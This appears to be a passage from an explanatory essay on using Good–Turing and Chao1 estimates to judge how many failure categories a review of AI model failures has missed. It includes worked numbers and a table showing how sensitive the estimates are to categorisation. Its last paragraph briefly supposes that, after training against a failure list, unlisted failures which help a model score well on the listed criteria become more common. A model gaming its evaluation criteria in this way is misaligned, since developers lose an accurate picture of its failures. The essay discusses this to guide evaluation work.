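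Suppose reviewers have sorted 200 failures into 30 categories, 12 of which contain a single failure. The estimate is 12/200, so about 6% of further failures would be of a new kind. The reasoning treats one of the 200, picked at random, as the next to arrive. That failure would be new to the reviewers only if no other failure in the sample shared its category, which is true of 12 of the 200. With a sample this small, the estimate is rough, and a standard approximation puts the 95% range at about 1% to 11%.

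The Chao1 formula estimates how many categories exist in all. It also uses the number of categories seen exactly twice, here six:

total ≥ categories seen + (seen once)² / (2 × seen twice) = 30 + 12² / (2 × 6) = 42

If many categories have appeared once and few have appeared twice, there are probably many more that have not appeared at all. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies the formula to music, stresses that it gives only a minimum for the number of unseen categories. The list therefore contains at most 71% of the categories (30 of 42), though it covers about 94% of individual failures because the missing categories are rare. AdaMAST's requirement of 0.70 coverage is a threshold for accepting a list, so it doesn't estimate what the list lacks by either measure.

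*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought these methods to software testing. A fuzzer feeds a program automatically generated inputs, and Böhme treats each new kind of behaviour as a species. The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next input will reveal a new species, which helps a tester decide when to stop. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that if no input has exposed an error so far, this estimate is also an upper bound on the chance that the next one will. By the same reasoning, if none of the 200 failures was dangerous, the estimated share of further failures that are dangerous is at most about 6%, so a service with 10,000 failures a day could still have 600 dangerous ones.

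Researchers have recently used these estimates on language models, though not to count failure categories. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) searched for short instructions, similar to rubric items, that improve a model's performance on a task, such as "no filler words" for judging concise writing. The researchers gathered instructions from the web, a model's suggestions and an automatic prompt optimiser, then used a version of Chao1 to estimate how many useful ones they had not found. *Forking* (2026) used Good–Turing to predict how often new text would continue in a way that the training text had not. The estimate closely followed the pattern in the actual rates but was too low overall.

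### What the counts leave out

The estimates depend heavily on how finely the reviewers divide the failures. One reader might merge the 12 single failures into six pairs, while another might split each of the six existing pairs in two. The last column uses Spangher and colleagues' version of Chao1, which still works if no category has appeared exactly twice:

total ≥ categories seen + once × (once − 1) / (2 × (twice + 1))

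| | Categories | Seen once | Seen twice | Further failures of a new kind | Estimated minimum total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single failures merged | 24 | 0 | 12 | 0% | 24 |
| Original categories | 30 | 12 | 6 | 6% | 39 |
| Pairs split | 36 | 24 | 0 | 12% | 312 |

All three rows describe the same 200 failures. A developer can compare estimates over time only if the reviewers keep dividing failures in the same way. The estimated total is much more sensitive to that division than the percentage is.

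The counts also cover only what the search could have found. Spangher and colleagues say that their estimate applies to their own sampling process, not to everything that exists. If reviewers read only conversations in which the user complained, the 6% doesn't cover failures that please people. Adding a second search method helps less than it seems to. On two tasks, Karkehabadi and colleagues' method missed 10.5% of the experts' criteria, and a single request to the same model missed 17.1%. If the misses had been unrelated, about 2% of the criteria would have escaped both methods. In fact 6.6% did, so many of their misses overlapped.

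Rare, severe failures are the hardest to allow for. A fault that accounts for one failure in 10,000 has a 98% chance of not appearing among 200, and the estimates give a severe failure, such as a burst flask, no more weight than a clumsy sentence. Spangher and colleagues faced a similar problem with instructions that might have an unusually large effect. They tried to model the largest effects statistically, but the fit broke down. Forecasts also become less reliable the further ahead they reach. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) explains that the Good–Toulmin method, which predicts how many new species a further sample will contain, works well until the new sample is larger than the original, when it can become unstable. A review of 200 failures can therefore support a forecast about the next 200, but not about a year of use.

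Training against the list changes the mix of failures. Suppose a model produces 1,000 failures a week, of which 940 are on the list and 60 are not. Training removes nine tenths of the listed failures and none of the unlisted ones, leaving 94 listed and 60 unlisted. The unlisted share has risen from 6% to 39%. If the unlisted failures also help the model score well on the listed criteria and become twice as common, the share is 56%. The old estimate described the model before training, so the developer needs a new sample of failures from the trained model.
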